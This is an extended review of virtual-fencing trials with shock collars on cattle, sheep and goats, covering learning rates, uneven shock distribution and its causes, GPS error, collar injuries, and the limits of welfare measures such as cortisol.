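In the largest training trial, from Germany, Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026, *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*) put eShepherd collars on 171 Angus and Salers cattle for 12 days in a two-hectare paddock surrounded by an electric wire. They moved the virtual boundary several times, from 5 metres inside the wire to 50 metres and then to the opposite side, so that the cattle could not just learn to avoid one place. The collars worked only in daylight and stopped after three pulses in a row.

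The herd got 3,817 warnings and 1,544 pulses, or about nine pulses per animal, which gives a success ratio of 0.60 over the whole trial. The ratio rose from 0.50 on the first day to 0.83 on the last according to the paper's text, but from 0.64 to 0.74 according to its table of model estimates. It dipped on the sixth day, when someone had accidentally put feed near the boundary. Eighteen animals crossed the boundary on the second day, 18 on the third, one on the fourth and none after that.

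Pinto and colleagues also counted the pulses each animal got before her first day with a success ratio of at least 0.8. The average was about eight for the young cattle and the adults and 11 for those in between, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 102 of the 171 reached that ratio within 12 days. Some of the other 69 may have had few opportunities, and four animals never set off their collars.

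Age seemed to affect the success ratio, which fell from 0.8 to 0.7 in cattle under 13 months and rose from 0.45 to 0.9 in those over two years. This finding needs caution because the model estimates give young cattle 0.49 warnings and 0.70 pulses a day, which cannot both be right because every pulse follows a warning. The model also seems to have treated more than 600,000 collar records as independent observations, although 171 animals over 12 days make only 2,052 animal-days. That would make small differences look far more certain than they are.

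The effect of breed is also hard to judge from this herd. Salers got about twice as many pulses a day as Angus (0.79 against 0.40), but there were 125 Angus and only 46 Salers, and the researchers suspected that individual differences mattered more. Differences between animals accounted for 39% of the variation in the daily success ratio. The number of pulses an animal got in the first two days was unrelated to how fast it learned afterwards, so a farmer has no reason to think that a harsher start will produce quicker learners.

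Perea and colleagues compared two breeds more cleanly, using three pens of ten cows per breed over 18 days. Angus-Hereford cows got more pulses per warning than Rarámuri Criollo, a calmer breed from northern Mexico. Individuals again differed widely, and one Angus-Hereford cow had 34 warnings and 15 pulses on the first day the fence was on.

*Behavioral Adaptations of Nursing Brangus Cows to Virtual Fencing* (Nyamuryekung’e, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes training 28 cows in New Mexico whose calves wore no collars. The cows lived in a bare pen with hay at three feeding stations. They could eat at all three for three days, then the fence closed off one station for the next three, and the whole cycle was repeated. The cows received 305 warnings and 101 pulses in total. Pulses fell from 0.7 per cow per day in the first period with the fence on to 0.2 in the second, and warnings fell from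 1.9 to 0.6. All ten escapes happened in the first period, and four cows accounted for them. Three days with the fence off had evidently not undone the training, perhaps because nothing happened in that time to contradict what the cows had learned.

Unexpectedly, experienced cows in that trial didn't turn much earlier in Nofence's warning, which rises in pitch as the pulse gets closer. The average warning lasted 11.9 seconds in the first spell and 11.7 in the second.

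The table compares these two trials with two on dairy cows. For trials that counted pulses per warning, the table shows one minus that figure.

| Trial | Animals | Early success ratio | Later success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | 171 beef cattle | 0.50 or 0.64 (day 1) | 0.83 or 0.74 (day 12) |
| Nyamuryekung’e and colleagues | 28 beef cows | 0.64 (first three days with the fence on) | 0.78 (next three) |
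| Lomax and colleagues | 12 dairy cows | 0.80 (days 1 to 3) | 0.88 (days 4 to 6) |
| *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* | 32 dairy cows | 0.66 (training) | 0.93 to 0.98 (fourth week) |

The ratio rose in every trial, although the rise among the Brangus cows could be due to chance. But averages can hide differences between animals. Lomax and colleagues' cows stayed in the right area 99% of the time, yet individual cows averaged from 1 to 6.5 pulses a day.

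The longest of these trials lasted a year, at Oklahoma State University. *Virtual fencing delivers 99pc sheep, 96pc cattle compliance in US grazing trial* (Nason, 2026) reports a field-day talk by Megan Weil, a master's student who worked on the trial. The animals wore Nofence collars, and sheep and cattle grazed either together or within separate boundaries. Compliance was 99% in sheep and 96% in cattle, and the number of pulses fell during the trial.

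"Compliance" here measures position, like the containment rate that Nofence advertises. Each collar logged a position every 15 minutes, or about 96 a day, and the figure is presumably the share of these that fell inside the boundary. If so, 96% could mean that every cow spent about an hour a day outside, or that one cow in 25 was always outside.

### Learning from the herd

Cattle watch each other, so a cow can stay inside a virtual fence by copying the others, without understanding how the fence works. Biologists distinguish social facilitation, in which one animal's behaviour triggers the same behaviour in another, from social learning, in which the second animal still behaves that way when the first is gone.

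Keshavarzi and colleagues watched 64 young steers, in groups of eight, during their first three days with a virtual fence. On the 179 occasions when at least one steer set off a collar, an average of 76% of the other steers went back with the leader without getting any cue themselves on that occasion. Cattle also turn together when they are just grazing, but less often. In events of similar length, 53% followed with no fence and 81% with one.

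Of the 64 steers, 63 stopped or turned at their own warning sound at least once before receiving their first pulse, and on average they did this about four times. They could not yet have linked the sound to a shock of their own. They may have been copying the others or pausing at a strange noise, but a success ratio counts each of these responses as a success.

Following the herd seems to help animals learn. Steers that heard more warnings before their first pulse later responded to the sound alone more often, though the correlation was modest (0.34). However, Simonsen, Husted and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Social Facilitation and Introduction Methods for Cattle*, found no sign that experienced companions made new cattle better at avoiding pulses. Introducing the fence gradually worked better than introducing it all at once.

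Training in a group becomes a risk when the herd changes. Colusso and colleagues trained some of their 23 cows alone and others in groups of five or six, then swapped them. Group-trained cows that then faced the boundary alone had an 88% chance of setting off the collar, the same as untrained cows tested alone. Cows trained alone and then tested in a group had a 36% chance. The researchers concluded that the group-trained cows had been relying on their companions.

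That is plausible, but an animal also sets off the collar when it hears the sound and turns back correctly. The share of warnings that ended in a pulse was 26% in one treatment and 27% in the other. The researchers also recovered only 51 complete collar records out of 138. The swap is stronger evidence that a group shields its members from the boundary than that they fail to learn.

Training every cow alone would be impractical on a farm, so Colusso and colleagues recommend longer training in groups. A more direct safeguard would be to check that each animal has set off her own collar and responded, since an animal can get through training without doing either. One of Perea and colleagues' cows received no warnings or pulses during her 18 days in the trial. She stayed inside the boundary, but nobody could know what she would do if she reached it alone.

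Cattle may also hear their neighbours' collars, since Colusso and colleagues could hear the sound from within 10 metres. A cow cannot stop a neighbour's warning by turning, and she never receives a shock after it. Hearing these warnings could help her learn by watching her neighbours, or it could make the sound a less reliable signal.

### Sheep and goats

Sheep follow each other at least as closely as cattle do. *Pre-Exposure to an Electrical Stimulus Primes Associative Pairing* reports that sheep trained alone had a 48% chance of receiving a pulse after each warning, compared with 19% for sheep trained in groups of five or six. Lee and Campbell report a trial in which collaring two thirds of a flock contained all the sheep as effectively as collaring every one. For cattle, however, Keshavarzi and colleagues thought every animal should wear a collar, because no single steer led consistently.

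In Oklahoma, the sheep surprised the researchers by doing better than the cattle, and a larger share of the sheep's warnings ended without a pulse. Weil said the cattle were "way more willing to push that boundary". The result does not prove that sheep understand the sound better, because a flock that stays together and rarely tests the boundary would also score well on both measures.

In *Automated Virtual Fencing Can Effectively Contain Sheep*, two small flocks wore adapted eShepherd units for five days and learned to respond to the sound alone about as well as cattle do. One night, sheep broke through the boundary, possibly after a fright, and stayed out for about eight hours until staff walked them back. The researchers had clipped the wool on the sheep's necks so the units would make good contact, and they thought a collar might suit only some breeds.

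There is less evidence on goats, but the success ratio comes from a study of commercial goat herds in Norway, which concluded that goats can adapt to virtual fencing.

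## Which animals keep being shocked, and why?

Average pulse counts fall quickly after a herd is trained, but a few animals keep getting pulses for weeks. The Animal Welfare Committee reported that two or three animals often receive 30% to 50% of a day's warning cues. It did not give herd sizes, so we can't tell how uneven that is. Three animals receiving half the cues would be an equal share in a group of six, but far more than that in a group of a hundred. The figure also counts warnings, most of which end without a pulse.

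### How the pulses are spread

The clearest figures on electric pulses come from four small herds. Lomax and colleagues published daily averages for each of their 12 dairy cows, and two cows received about 37% of the pulses and 40% of the warnings.

Verdon, Horton and Rawnsley (2021), in *A Case Study on the Use of Virtual Fencing*, kept ten Angus heifers in Tasmania between a virtual front fence and a virtual back fence. Four of the heifers received 71% of the electric pulses in one three-day period and 79% in the next. The heifers averaged 42 pulses a day each over the trial, so those four must have averaged about 75.

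Two Danish trials used Nofence collars on the island of Fanø. *Is Virtual Fencing an Effective Way of Enclosing Cattle?* (Aaser, Staahltoft and colleagues, 2022) followed 12 Angus cows on coastal meadow and dunes. *The Effectiveness of Virtual Fencing of Bull Calves* (Staahltoft, Aaser and colleagues, 2023) followed 17 young Angus bulls on narrow strips of grass whose boundaries moved about once a day.

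| Trial | Animals and length | Average pulses per animal per day | Most-shocked animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lomax and colleagues | 12 dairy cows, 6 days | 2.3 | One cow, about 6 a day |
| Verdon and colleagues | 10 beef heifers, 9 days | 42 | Four heifers, about 75 a day each |
| Aaser and colleagues | 12 beef cows, 139 days | 0.12 | One cow, 0.19 a day |
| Staahltoft and colleagues | 17 bull calves, 89 days | 1.0 | One calf, 2.0 a day |

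The most-shocked animal got between 1.6 and 2.7 times the average in the three herds with individual totals. The gap looks wider in a bigger herd. Verdon (2023), in *Managing dairy cows with Halter virtual-fencing technology*, reported on 80 dairy cows over the four weeks after training. In the third week, the median cow got one pulse in the paddock, while the top 5% each got at least 12. Including the walk to the dairy, the minimum for the top 5% ranged from 8 to 18 pulses a week.

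Halter's *Research into virtual fencing* sums up the Tasmanian work differently, reporting that most cows received fewer than three pulses a week after training. Both descriptions are fair. The herd did improve, and Farmonline's *Tasmanian virtual fencing study finds cows learn system quickly* reported that the share of cows avoiding a pulse rose from 8% in the first week to 40% in the fourth. But a figure for "most cows" leaves out the minority that still received three or more pulses a week.

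The number of warnings an animal gets only roughly predicts how many pulses it gets. In Pinto and colleagues' German herd, one animal had 101 warnings and only 11 pulses, while the average was 22 warnings and 9 pulses. Among the Danish bull calves, more active animals got more warnings but not more pulses. Among the Danish cows, however, those with more warnings tended to get more pulses (a correlation of 0.76).

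Cows that got the most warnings in the first two weeks also tended to get the most over the following months, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.80 across the three stages of the trial. Whatever sets these cows apart therefore tends to last, and a farmer could probably identify them early.

### Learning, hearing and rank

The most obvious explanation is that some animals learn slowly, and some may never learn. *Stakeholder Challenges and Opportunities of GPS Shock Collars* (McCormick and Stokes, 2023) cites reports of cows and goats that freeze after the sound and the shock instead of turning. Lomax and colleagues warn that an animal that never connects the sound with the shock may become helpless and stop trying to escape.

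But failed learning explains little of the inequality in shocks in the trials with individual data. Lomax and colleagues' most-shocked cow got a pulse after 19% of her warnings, close to the herd average of about 16%. She got more pulses mainly because she had nearly three times as many warnings as the average cow. The four Tasmanian heifers had also learned the sound. Over the three days of training, 18% of their warnings led to a pulse, against 14% for the other heifers.

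A deaf animal would get every shock without warning. The Animal Welfare Committee mentions that an animal may lose its hearing after it has learned the system, but gives no numbers. Retraining with a sound would not help a deaf animal, though a system with a vibration cue might.

The role of low rank is harder to study, because an animal may receive a pulse after only moving out of another's way. Subordinate cows keep their distance from dominant ones. The committee thought that herdmates might push some of the repeatedly shocked cows into the boundary, and that others might break through it to escape bullying. The farmer in the Danish trial saw bull calves push each other over the line. Twelve of the 17 calves broke out at least once, and the 19 escapes had a median length of two minutes, which fits being pushed out better than escaping deliberately. The five calves that never broke out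 also received the fewest pulses. They may have been harder to push around, or less curious. Staahltoft and colleagues did not measure rank, so their data cannot show whether it explains the difference.

### Wanting something on the other side

Some animals seem to test the boundary on purpose. The Animal Welfare Committee describes cattle that graze into the zone where the warning sounds and lead the others onto new grass. It had seen unpublished research linking boundary testing with weight gain, so the animals that receive the most cues may benefit from testing the boundary.

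In the first three days, one of Lomax and colleagues' cows spent 40% of her time in the strip next to the virtual fence, compared with an average of 17% for the others, and she had the second-highest number of pulses. Temperament may also play a part. *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland* found that proactive cows encountered the fence more often than less proactive ones, although both groups stayed inside over 99% of the time.

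Hungrier cows try harder to cross the boundary. Halter reports a seasonal rise in shocks when cows graze crops and during the dry period, the weeks before calving when farmers stop milking them and restrict their feed. The company says the rate drops quickly in spring, but gives no numbers for the increase. It also says most cows still need only the weakest pulse during the rise, which would mean they get shocks of the same strength more often.

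Experiments with feed suggest the same. When misplaced feed drew the German herd to the boundary, more animals challenged the fence and the success ratio fell to 0.56 for the day. Perea and colleagues closed off feeding stations on purpose, and their cows got the most pulses on the first day of the first closure. The number fell over the following days and with repeated closures, even though the feed was still there.

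The Tasmanian heifers did not fit this pattern. They did not receive more pulses as the grass inside the virtual fence ran down over each three-day period, and they gained as much weight as heifers behind an electric fence. They were probably seeking company rather than food.

**Herdmates.** Verdon and colleagues split a single mob of 40 heifers into four groups and grazed them in adjacent lanes, two with virtual fences and two with electric ones. Heifers in the problem group could at first stand next to familiar animals across the side fence. As the grazing areas moved, that contact shrank and then ended, but the heifers could still see their former companions. Pulses rose at the same time. Heifers in the other virtual-fence group kept contact with their neighbours and averaged nine pulses a day each, compared with 42 in the problem group.

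One heifer apparently led the crossings. Two thirds of her crossings happened when no other heifer was beyond the line, compared with about one third for the rest of the group. The researchers searched the collar logs of the four most-shocked heifers and found no technical fault.

Separation from companions is a likely explanation, but not the only one. Before the groups were split, the same four heifers had received about twice as many pulses in training as the others (13 against six), so temperament probably mattered too. Verdon and colleagues also suspected that an earlier failed training session might have made the heifers more willing to tolerate the shock. With only two groups on virtual fences, they could not separate these explanations.

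Many beef farmers put collars on cows but not on their calves. The calves can then walk ahead onto fresh grass, which helps them grow and eases the strain on the cow of feeding them. Some farmers told the Animal Welfare Committee that cows accept this calmly. Others said that when calves were about six months old and began to stray further, a few mothers became distressed and broke through the boundary. The committee found no British evidence on ewes or goats with young.

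All the Danish cows calved during their trial, and the herd still averaged fewer than one pulse per cow per week. That is mildly reassuring, but Aaser and colleagues did not examine whether the pulses clustered around calving.

### Panic

A frightened herd can receive as many shocks in seconds as it otherwise would in months. The 12 Danish cows received 197 pulses in 139 days, and 104 of those came from three mass escapes. The first happened on the first day, when the cows first felt the shock. The second happened when the boundary lay just across a ditch, so that cows got a pulse halfway over and could only go forward. The third happened after a journalist flew a drone low over the herd. All 12 cows escaped in two of these events and eight in the other. They received an average of just over three pulses per cow in each escape, and three is the most that a Nofence collar gives before it stops.

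In Tasmania, the first training session ended just before midnight, when all 40 heifers suddenly ran through the virtual boundary for reasons nobody identified. The movement spread from one group to the other three within 40 seconds, and some heifers ended up as far as 650 metres outside their area. Later in the trial, a vehicle startled one group across its back fence, and the heifers rested on the far side for 90 minutes before the collars got them back in.

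Users told the Animal Welfare Committee that most escapes follow a fright, such as a dog, thunder, an aircraft or a strange vehicle. Panic also spreads pulses more evenly across the herd than the other causes do, because it affects bold and timid animals alike. That may be one reason the Danish cows received fairly similar numbers of pulses, between 11 and 26 each.

### When the fence is at fault

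A cow standing still can get a warning, and possibly a pulse, if her collar's satellite position drifts. Pinto and colleagues had a person carry three eShepherd collars along a surveyed 50-metre route and found an average error of 1.2 metres when moving and 1.0 metre when still. They cite tests of other commercial collars that found errors of about 3 metres when still and 7 to 11 metres when moving. The prototype eShepherd collars in Verdon and colleagues' trial had a standard deviation of 8 metres.

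Suppose the error in a collar's position fixes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 metres, and a cow is lying 8 metres inside the boundary. About one fix in six would put her outside. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, this would almost never happen. One bad fix does not necessarily cause a pulse, because controllers also use heading and speed. Nofence's software has a status called "Maybe Out Of Fence" for an animal whose position is outside but too uncertain to justify a warning.

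Drift gets worse on slopes and in woodland. If the boundary runs close to a water trough or a patch of shade, drift can temporarily cut the herd off from it, giving a thirsty animal a reason to cross the boundary.

Each collar works out its own position, so one animal may hear a warning or get a shock while the animal beside it gets nothing. The committee received reports of this. Pinto and colleagues point out that such errors could explain some of the differences between individuals in a dense herd.

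Random errors should average out over several months, though, and the differences among the Danish cows persisted. A collar that was always slightly worse than the others would explain them better. Eleven of the 12 cows each kept the same collar throughout, so the effect of a bad collar can't be separated from that of a stubborn cow.

Late in the Danish cow trial, a new boundary let the herd graze on both sides of a gravel road but not on the road itself. The cows had to follow the boundary to a gap to cross, and warnings rose sharply. In a narrow area, an animal that turns away from one boundary may soon meet another. A sharp corner can trap an animal or let a dominant herdmate pin it in. The Animal Welfare Committee recommends wide angles, or square paddocks with the corners cut off.

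The two Danish trials give a rough idea of how much tight grazing increases shocks. The bull calves on narrow, moving strips got more than eight times as many pulses per animal per day as the cows on large areas. The breed, collar and island were the same, but the calves were younger and male, so the strips may not account for the whole difference. McCormick and Stokes, who interviewed eight people involved with virtual fencing in Britain, also concluded that the risk to welfare was greatest in tight paddocks.

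**Lost connection.** When the phone signal drops, the boundary stored in the collar may be out of date. If the farmer moves the herd and one collar misses the update, the animal wearing it could get pulses for following the herd onto the new grass. The farmer might not know, because the collar also can't report her position. One system lets a person nearby switch the collar off over Bluetooth.

Trained cattle turn round when they hear the warning sound, which can get them shocked if a virtual fence moves up on them from behind. Suppose a cow is facing north and the fence approaches from the south. When the sound starts, she turns round and is now facing the fence. If she walks on, she goes further into the forbidden area and gets a pulse. The Animal Welfare Committee expected cattle in this position to turn round and round. Even a cow who stands still can get a shock, and she can't connect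 it to anything she did.

A back fence that switches on after the animals have left is much safer. Verdon and colleagues waited until all the heifers had walked into the new area, which took about 45 minutes in training, before closing off the old area. The committee estimated that training takes two to four weeks for moving fences and five to seven days for a fixed boundary. It had seen no evidence on how cattle respond to a creeping fence.

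### Why the causes look alike in the log

For almost all of these causes, the collar records the same data: a warning, a pulse, and a position at or beyond the line. Nofence's collars also record the length of the warning and, every half hour, a count of the animal's movement. None of these data show whether another cow pushed the animal, a calf was calling, or a trough was empty.

Pulse counts may overstate how many shocks an animal received. Verdon and colleagues discarded 6% of their pulse records because the logged values were so low that the shock had probably failed to reach the animal. A heifer with poor electrode contact might walk on through several logged pulses and look stubborn.

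Patterns across time and across the herd can narrow things down, and a few simple checks could do the rest.

| Possible cause | Pattern in the log | Check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has not learned the sound | Pulses follow most warnings, everywhere and from the start | Watch her response at a simple, straight boundary |
| Deafness | The same pattern, in an animal that used to respond | Play the sound away from any boundary and watch her ears and head |
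| Pushed by herdmates | Brief crossings with another collar close behind | Watch or film the herd at the trough and on fresh grass |
| Hunger | Pulses rise across the herd as the grass runs down | Measure the grass, check body condition, offer more feed |
| Calf or companions outside | Repeated crossings in one direction | Find out who is on that side and reunite them |
| Panic | Many collars triggered within seconds, at speed | Ask about dogs, vehicles and aircraft |
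| Drift or a faulty collar | Pulses while the animal is lying or standing still | Swap two animals' collars and see which animal gets the pulses |

Swapping collars between cows is the easiest of these checks, and it would show whether the repeated pulses are due to the collar or the cow, which the Danish data don't settle. If the pulses follow the collar to another cow, the collar is the cause.

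The other checks need someone who understands cattle behaviour to be there at the right time of day. In Tasmania, boundary challenges peaked around sunset. One conservation manager interviewed by McCormick and Stokes said of the group looking after the animals, "We're not stock people". Fisher and Cornish want animals removed quickly, whether they fail to learn or choose to push through. Removal protects the animal whatever the cause, but it doesn't fix a badly drawn corner, so the next cow will get caught there too.

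### Do resistant cows "fully understand the system"?

In the February 2025 edition of its *System overview*, Halter wrote that a very small proportion of animals resist the weakest pulse. The company says its behaviour monitoring shows that these animals "fully understand the system" and need a stronger shock, several shocks, or both. About 300,000 animals wore its collars at the time, so even 1% would have been 3,000.

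Independent evidence supports part of this. The four Tasmanian heifers in eShepherd collars knew what the sound meant and stayed inside the fence for the first three days, but received most of the group's pulses when their circumstances changed. An animal can therefore understand the rule and still break it repeatedly. The Danish bull calves may offer another hint. After a few weeks, their warnings settled at 8 to 10 seconds long, perhaps because the calves had worked out how long they could safely wait.

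Verdon's trial of Halter collars also had favourable results. In the paddock, even a cow that ignored the sound more often than 95% of the herd got 7 to 12 pulses per 100 sounds, depending on the week. But the top 5% of 80 cows is only four animals, too few to reveal a rare type that never learned.

Halter has not shown that all its resistant animals are like this. It has published neither its monitoring data nor the test it uses to decide that an animal understands. Its controller receives the same kind of information as any other collar, and a cow that keeps walking through a pulse may be deaf, frightened or badly placed. Individual cows also differ in how they perceive the shock, as Verdon noted in the 2026 comparison of shock strengths.

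Halter could test the claim with its existing records. A cow that understands the system should turn at the sound on most days and fail to turn only in particular circumstances, such as when she is hungry or near a certain gate. Failures should occur at about the same rate everywhere if she does not understand it. If most resistant cows fit the first pattern, Halter would be largely right that they understand the system. It would still have to find out why they cross, because a cow that knows she will be shocked and crosses anyway must have a strong reason.

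### Collar injuries and incidents

The collar can hurt an animal without giving a pulse. The Animal Welfare Committee knew of some hair loss under collars and isolated cases of skin damage, which it attributed to poor fitting, damaged collars and slow responses by farmers. It did not say how common these problems were. It had received no reports of trapped animals.

As an animal grows, a collar that was comfortable in spring may be too tight by autumn. Collars can slip off mature bulls, because their necks can be thicker than their heads. A battery that hangs below the neck can knock against the jaw or upper neck each time the animal lowers its head to graze. Committee members saw cattle graze normally with such collars, but thought the knocking might still annoy them.

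Collar weight matters more for smaller animals. Some British research institutions recommend keeping anything an animal wears below 2% of its body weight. By that rule, a 0.7 kg sheep collar suits only sheep heavier than 35 kg.

The trials recorded incidents more carefully than injuries. Three of the 17 Danish bull calves lost their collars during August, and one of them went six days without one. Most of the calves' escapes were short, but the longest lasted 66 minutes. In the Tasmanian trial of Halter collars, an obstruction on the track interrupted one group's walk to the dairy. Verdon excluded the data linked to it so that the reported figures would represent a typical system. This is reasonable for estimating an ordinary day, but the published range of pulses therefore leaves out a case in which the cows' way was blocked.

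## How can harm be measured in an animal that cannot report it?

A collar's log can show that a cow got 12 pulses in a week, but not how much they hurt or whether she was anxious in the days between them. To judge that, researchers use welfare proxies such as cortisol, lying time and weight gain. All of these also respond to things other than the collar, and scientists have not always agreed on what the proxies should represent.

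### Three meanings of welfare

*Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* describes three views of welfare. The oldest is about biological functioning, meaning whether the animal is healthy, grows and copes with its surroundings. Another is about affective state, or how the animal feels. The third is about natural living, or how free the animal is to behave as it would without human restrictions.

A cow in a collar can do well in one aspect of welfare and badly in another. She might gain weight but dread the warning sound, or feel calm in a strip of pasture too narrow for her to wander and explore.

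Until roughly the mid-2000s, the three views of welfare, based on functioning, feelings and natural living, seemed to conflict. Most scientists now treat functioning and feelings as parts of one system, because hunger and pain arise in the body and also affect it. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* keeps natural living as a benchmark for judging the restrictions people impose. According to *From concept to action*, a paper on zoos, some researchers put feelings first, arguing that an animal whose psychological needs are met will probably also be healthy and behave naturally. The reverse inference is much less reliable, since a healthy animal can be frightened or bored.

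People who object to the shock collars used in virtual fencing mostly worry about what the animals feel, but the easiest things to measure on a farm, weight and milk, are measures of how well the animals are functioning.

### What each proxy picks up

When an animal is under stress, its brain signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol, a hormone that frees stored energy. Cortisol or its breakdown products pass from the blood into milk, faeces and growing hair, each of which reflects cortisol levels over a different period. The table draws mainly on Lee and Campbell and on Hall Hansson's *Virtual fencing in cattle production* (2026), a Swedish master's thesis that reviews the literature.

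| Proxy | Period it reflects | Bears mainly on | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol in blood | The past few minutes to an hour | Functioning, and feelings indirectly | Handling, exercise, isolation, illness, time of day |
| Cortisol in milk | One or two hours before milking | The same | Time of day, heat, flies, handling |
| Cortisol in faeces | About 12 to 24 hours earlier | The same | Time of day, getting used to a new place |
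| Cortisol in hair | Weeks or months | The same | Any other long-lasting demand on the body |
| Heart rate and its variability | Seconds to minutes | The same | Walking and running |
| Body temperature | Minutes to an hour | The same | Weather, running |
| Lying, grazing and rumination time | Hours to days | Natural behaviour and functioning | Age, lameness, how much grass is left |
| Weight and milk yield | Days to weeks | Functioning | Feed, water, health, climate |
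| Calls | The moment | Feelings | Sociability, isolation from the herd |
| Startle or flight | The moment | Feelings | Novelty, learning, what the herd does |

A physiological proxy can miss a shock simply because of when the sample is taken. If a cow gets one pulse at noon, her blood cortisol may be back to normal by one o'clock, so a blood sample taken later that afternoon would not show the rise. Milk collected at four would probably not show it either. Faeces from the next morning might contain a trace. In hair, the pulse would add perhaps an hour of raised cortisol to several weeks of growth.

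Hair is better suited to detecting months of stress than a few seconds of stress a week. Time of day and the handling needed to take the sample hardly affect the measurement. *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing* (Liffen, Vaccargiu and colleagues, 2026) used hair samples in a 110-day trial on 30 heifers.

Blood samples best show when cortisol rose, but taking them can itself raise cortisol. *An Appraisal of Methods for Measuring Welfare of Grazing Ruminants* criticizes the near "silver bullet" status that cortisol has acquired despite such problems. Lee and Campbell recommend sampling within two or three minutes of catching the animal, before the adrenal glands respond. Alternatively, researchers can get the animals used to handling beforehand and include a control group that is only handled.

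Heart rate and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between beats, which usually falls under stress) both respond faster than cortisol. But trotting away from a boundary raises a cow's heart rate whether or not she is frightened. The monitor also needs a strap round her girth and a shaved patch of skin, and it is hard to keep in place for long in a field.

Stress can also raise body temperature, which researchers record with a small logger in the vagina or rectum. Shearing sheep or isolating them from the flock raises their temperature. Lee and Campbell doubt that the measure suits virtual fencing, since a pulse lasts a second or less and some animals get far more pulses than others.

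Sensors can record lying time for months without anyone touching the animal. Dairy cows generally need to lie down for about 12 hours a day, and a cow that lies down much less may be uncomfortable or afraid. Or she may be young, since older cows lie down more, or still looking for food because grass is short.

Stress can reduce weight and milk yield because the energy an animal spends coping is not available for growth or milk. With virtual fencing, better grazing could hide this effect by raising a herd's weight even if the pulses distressed it. A trial therefore has to give the comparison group the same amount and quality of grass.

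Calls are also hard to interpret. Cattle call more when they are alone or in an unfamiliar place, so a cow bellowing at a virtual boundary may be calling to a herdmate on the other side. In sheep, inherited sociability shapes bleats more than emotion does, according to *Vocal encoding of heritable sociability prevails over emotions in sheep bleats*.

The animal's immediate reaction is the only proxy for harm that researchers can tie to a particular cue. In *Acute behavioral responses of ewes to virtual fence cues*, Nyamuryekung’e, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) filmed 20 Norwegian ewes, ten wearing Nofence collars and ten wearing Monil collars, as they learned the system over two weeks. The collars gave 904 warning sounds and 128 pulses. The share of scored reactions in which a ewe calmly turned away rose from 54% in the first week to 73% in the second, and the share showing fear fell from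 10% to 4%.

Each ewe also carried a 76-gram capsule containing an activity sensor in her stomach. Movement rose around each cue and was back to its earlier level 12 minutes later. The researchers took this as a sign that the stress was brief, but a ewe that turns and walks away moves more than one that is grazing, whether or not she is stressed. The sensor data show that the interruption was short, but the evidence about fear comes from the film.

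### Why cortisol does not measure suffering

Scientists often describe a feeling by its arousal, which is how strongly the body is activated, and its valence, which is whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. *Towards a more practical attention bias test to assess affective state* gives the example of heart rate, which rises when an animal meets a predator, meets a mate or walks faster.

Cortisol has the same problem. Hall Hansson cites research in which stress hormone levels in horses and rats were similar during unpleasant events, during sex and after winning a contest. *Validation of complementary non-invasive tools for stress assessment in spotted paca* describes how hormone levels in faeces rose in captive black rhinos whose enclosures led to fighting, but also in captive hens and pig-like peccaries whose richer surroundings encouraged them to explore. A herd's cortisol might therefore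 rise after it walks onto fresh grass, for reasons unrelated to shocks.

Normal hormone levels can also mislead. Lee and Campbell point out that long-lasting stress can make the hormone system either more or less responsive, so a chronically stressed animal may have normal levels. *Laissez-Faire Stallions?*, a study of feral horses, describes animals that behaved as if stressed while their hormone levels stayed flat or fell.

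How quickly cortisol falls may be a better indicator of harm than how high it rises. Hall Hansson favours the view that an animal that is coping calms down soon after the event, while one facing something it cannot predict or control takes longer. If so, several samples over the hour after a shock would be more useful than one sample at the peak.

### Why an animal in pain can look normal

Watching an animal can also miss harm, because cattle and sheep are prey and may hide weakness that could attract a predator. *Pain pathophysiology and pharmacology of cattle* warns against mistaking their stoicism for insensitivity, because pain pathways are much the same across mammals. *A comprehensive tool box for large animal studies of intervertebral disc degeneration* mentions reports of sheep enduring severe injuries without obvious distress, and describes goats as more likely to cry out.

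*Sheep fatigue during transport* argues that we cannot assume there is no problem just because we do not see one. It makes this point in response to an industry interviewee who, to illustrate how hardy sheep are, described ewes drinking and nuzzling their lambs straight after a caesarean, "like nothing ever happened".

Another explanation is that the observer misses the signs. *The Neuroimmune Interface and Chronic Pain Through the Lens of Production Animals* contrasts a cat's owner, who may notice over some weeks that the cat no longer jumps onto the bench, with a farmer who looks after hundreds of animals and cannot know each one's habits. If that is the main difficulty, collars could help, because they record every animal's movements all day and might detect a change from its normal pattern.

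Trained observers can judge harm better than casual ones. In Qualitative Behaviour Assessment, an observer scores an animal on words such as "relaxed", "alert" and "playful". In BISAS's *Exploring the mind of farm animals to improve welfare*, Gareth Arnott of Queen's University Belfast reports convincing evidence that the scores agree with other validated measures. Some British farm assurance schemes now use the method. For pain after surgery, *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research* describes a validated scale for cattle that covers movement, appetite, interaction with others and signs such as licking the wound.

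A pain scale designed for the hours after an operation is little use for a shock lasting a second, so researchers score the immediate reaction. An animal that stands still is hard to score. In Verdon's trial of Halter's shock strengths, a cow that took no steps got the lowest score, so one that froze in fear would have too. Nyamuryekung'e and colleagues listed "no reaction" among the unwanted responses. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because an animal that stands still may be untroubled or afraid, as with the goat in 1987.

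### Testing a proxy on something known to be stressful

One way to interpret a proxy is to measure it in the same or similar animals during events whose severity is already partly known. *The Effect of Virtual Fencing Stimuli on Stress Responses and Behavior* did this in 2019 with 80 Merino ewes in Australia. The ewes had experienced shearing and sheepdogs, but not virtual fencing.

For two weeks the researchers got the ewes used to dummy collars, the test room and being held for blood samples. They then took the ewes into the room in groups of four and gave each group one of five treatments, with 16 ewes per treatment. They took blood just before the treatment and six times over the next four hours, logged body temperature every ten seconds, and filmed the ewes during the treatment and for 20 seconds afterwards.

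| Treatment | What the ewes experienced | Average peak cortisol (nmol/L) | Avoidance acts in the group during treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Standing in the room | 94 | 1 |
| Beep | Three two-second tones | 84 | 1 |
| Bark | Recorded barking | 98 | 5 |
| Electric pulse | Three pulses of about half a second each | 80 | 14 |
| Restraint | One minute held upside down, as for shearing | 155 | Not recorded |

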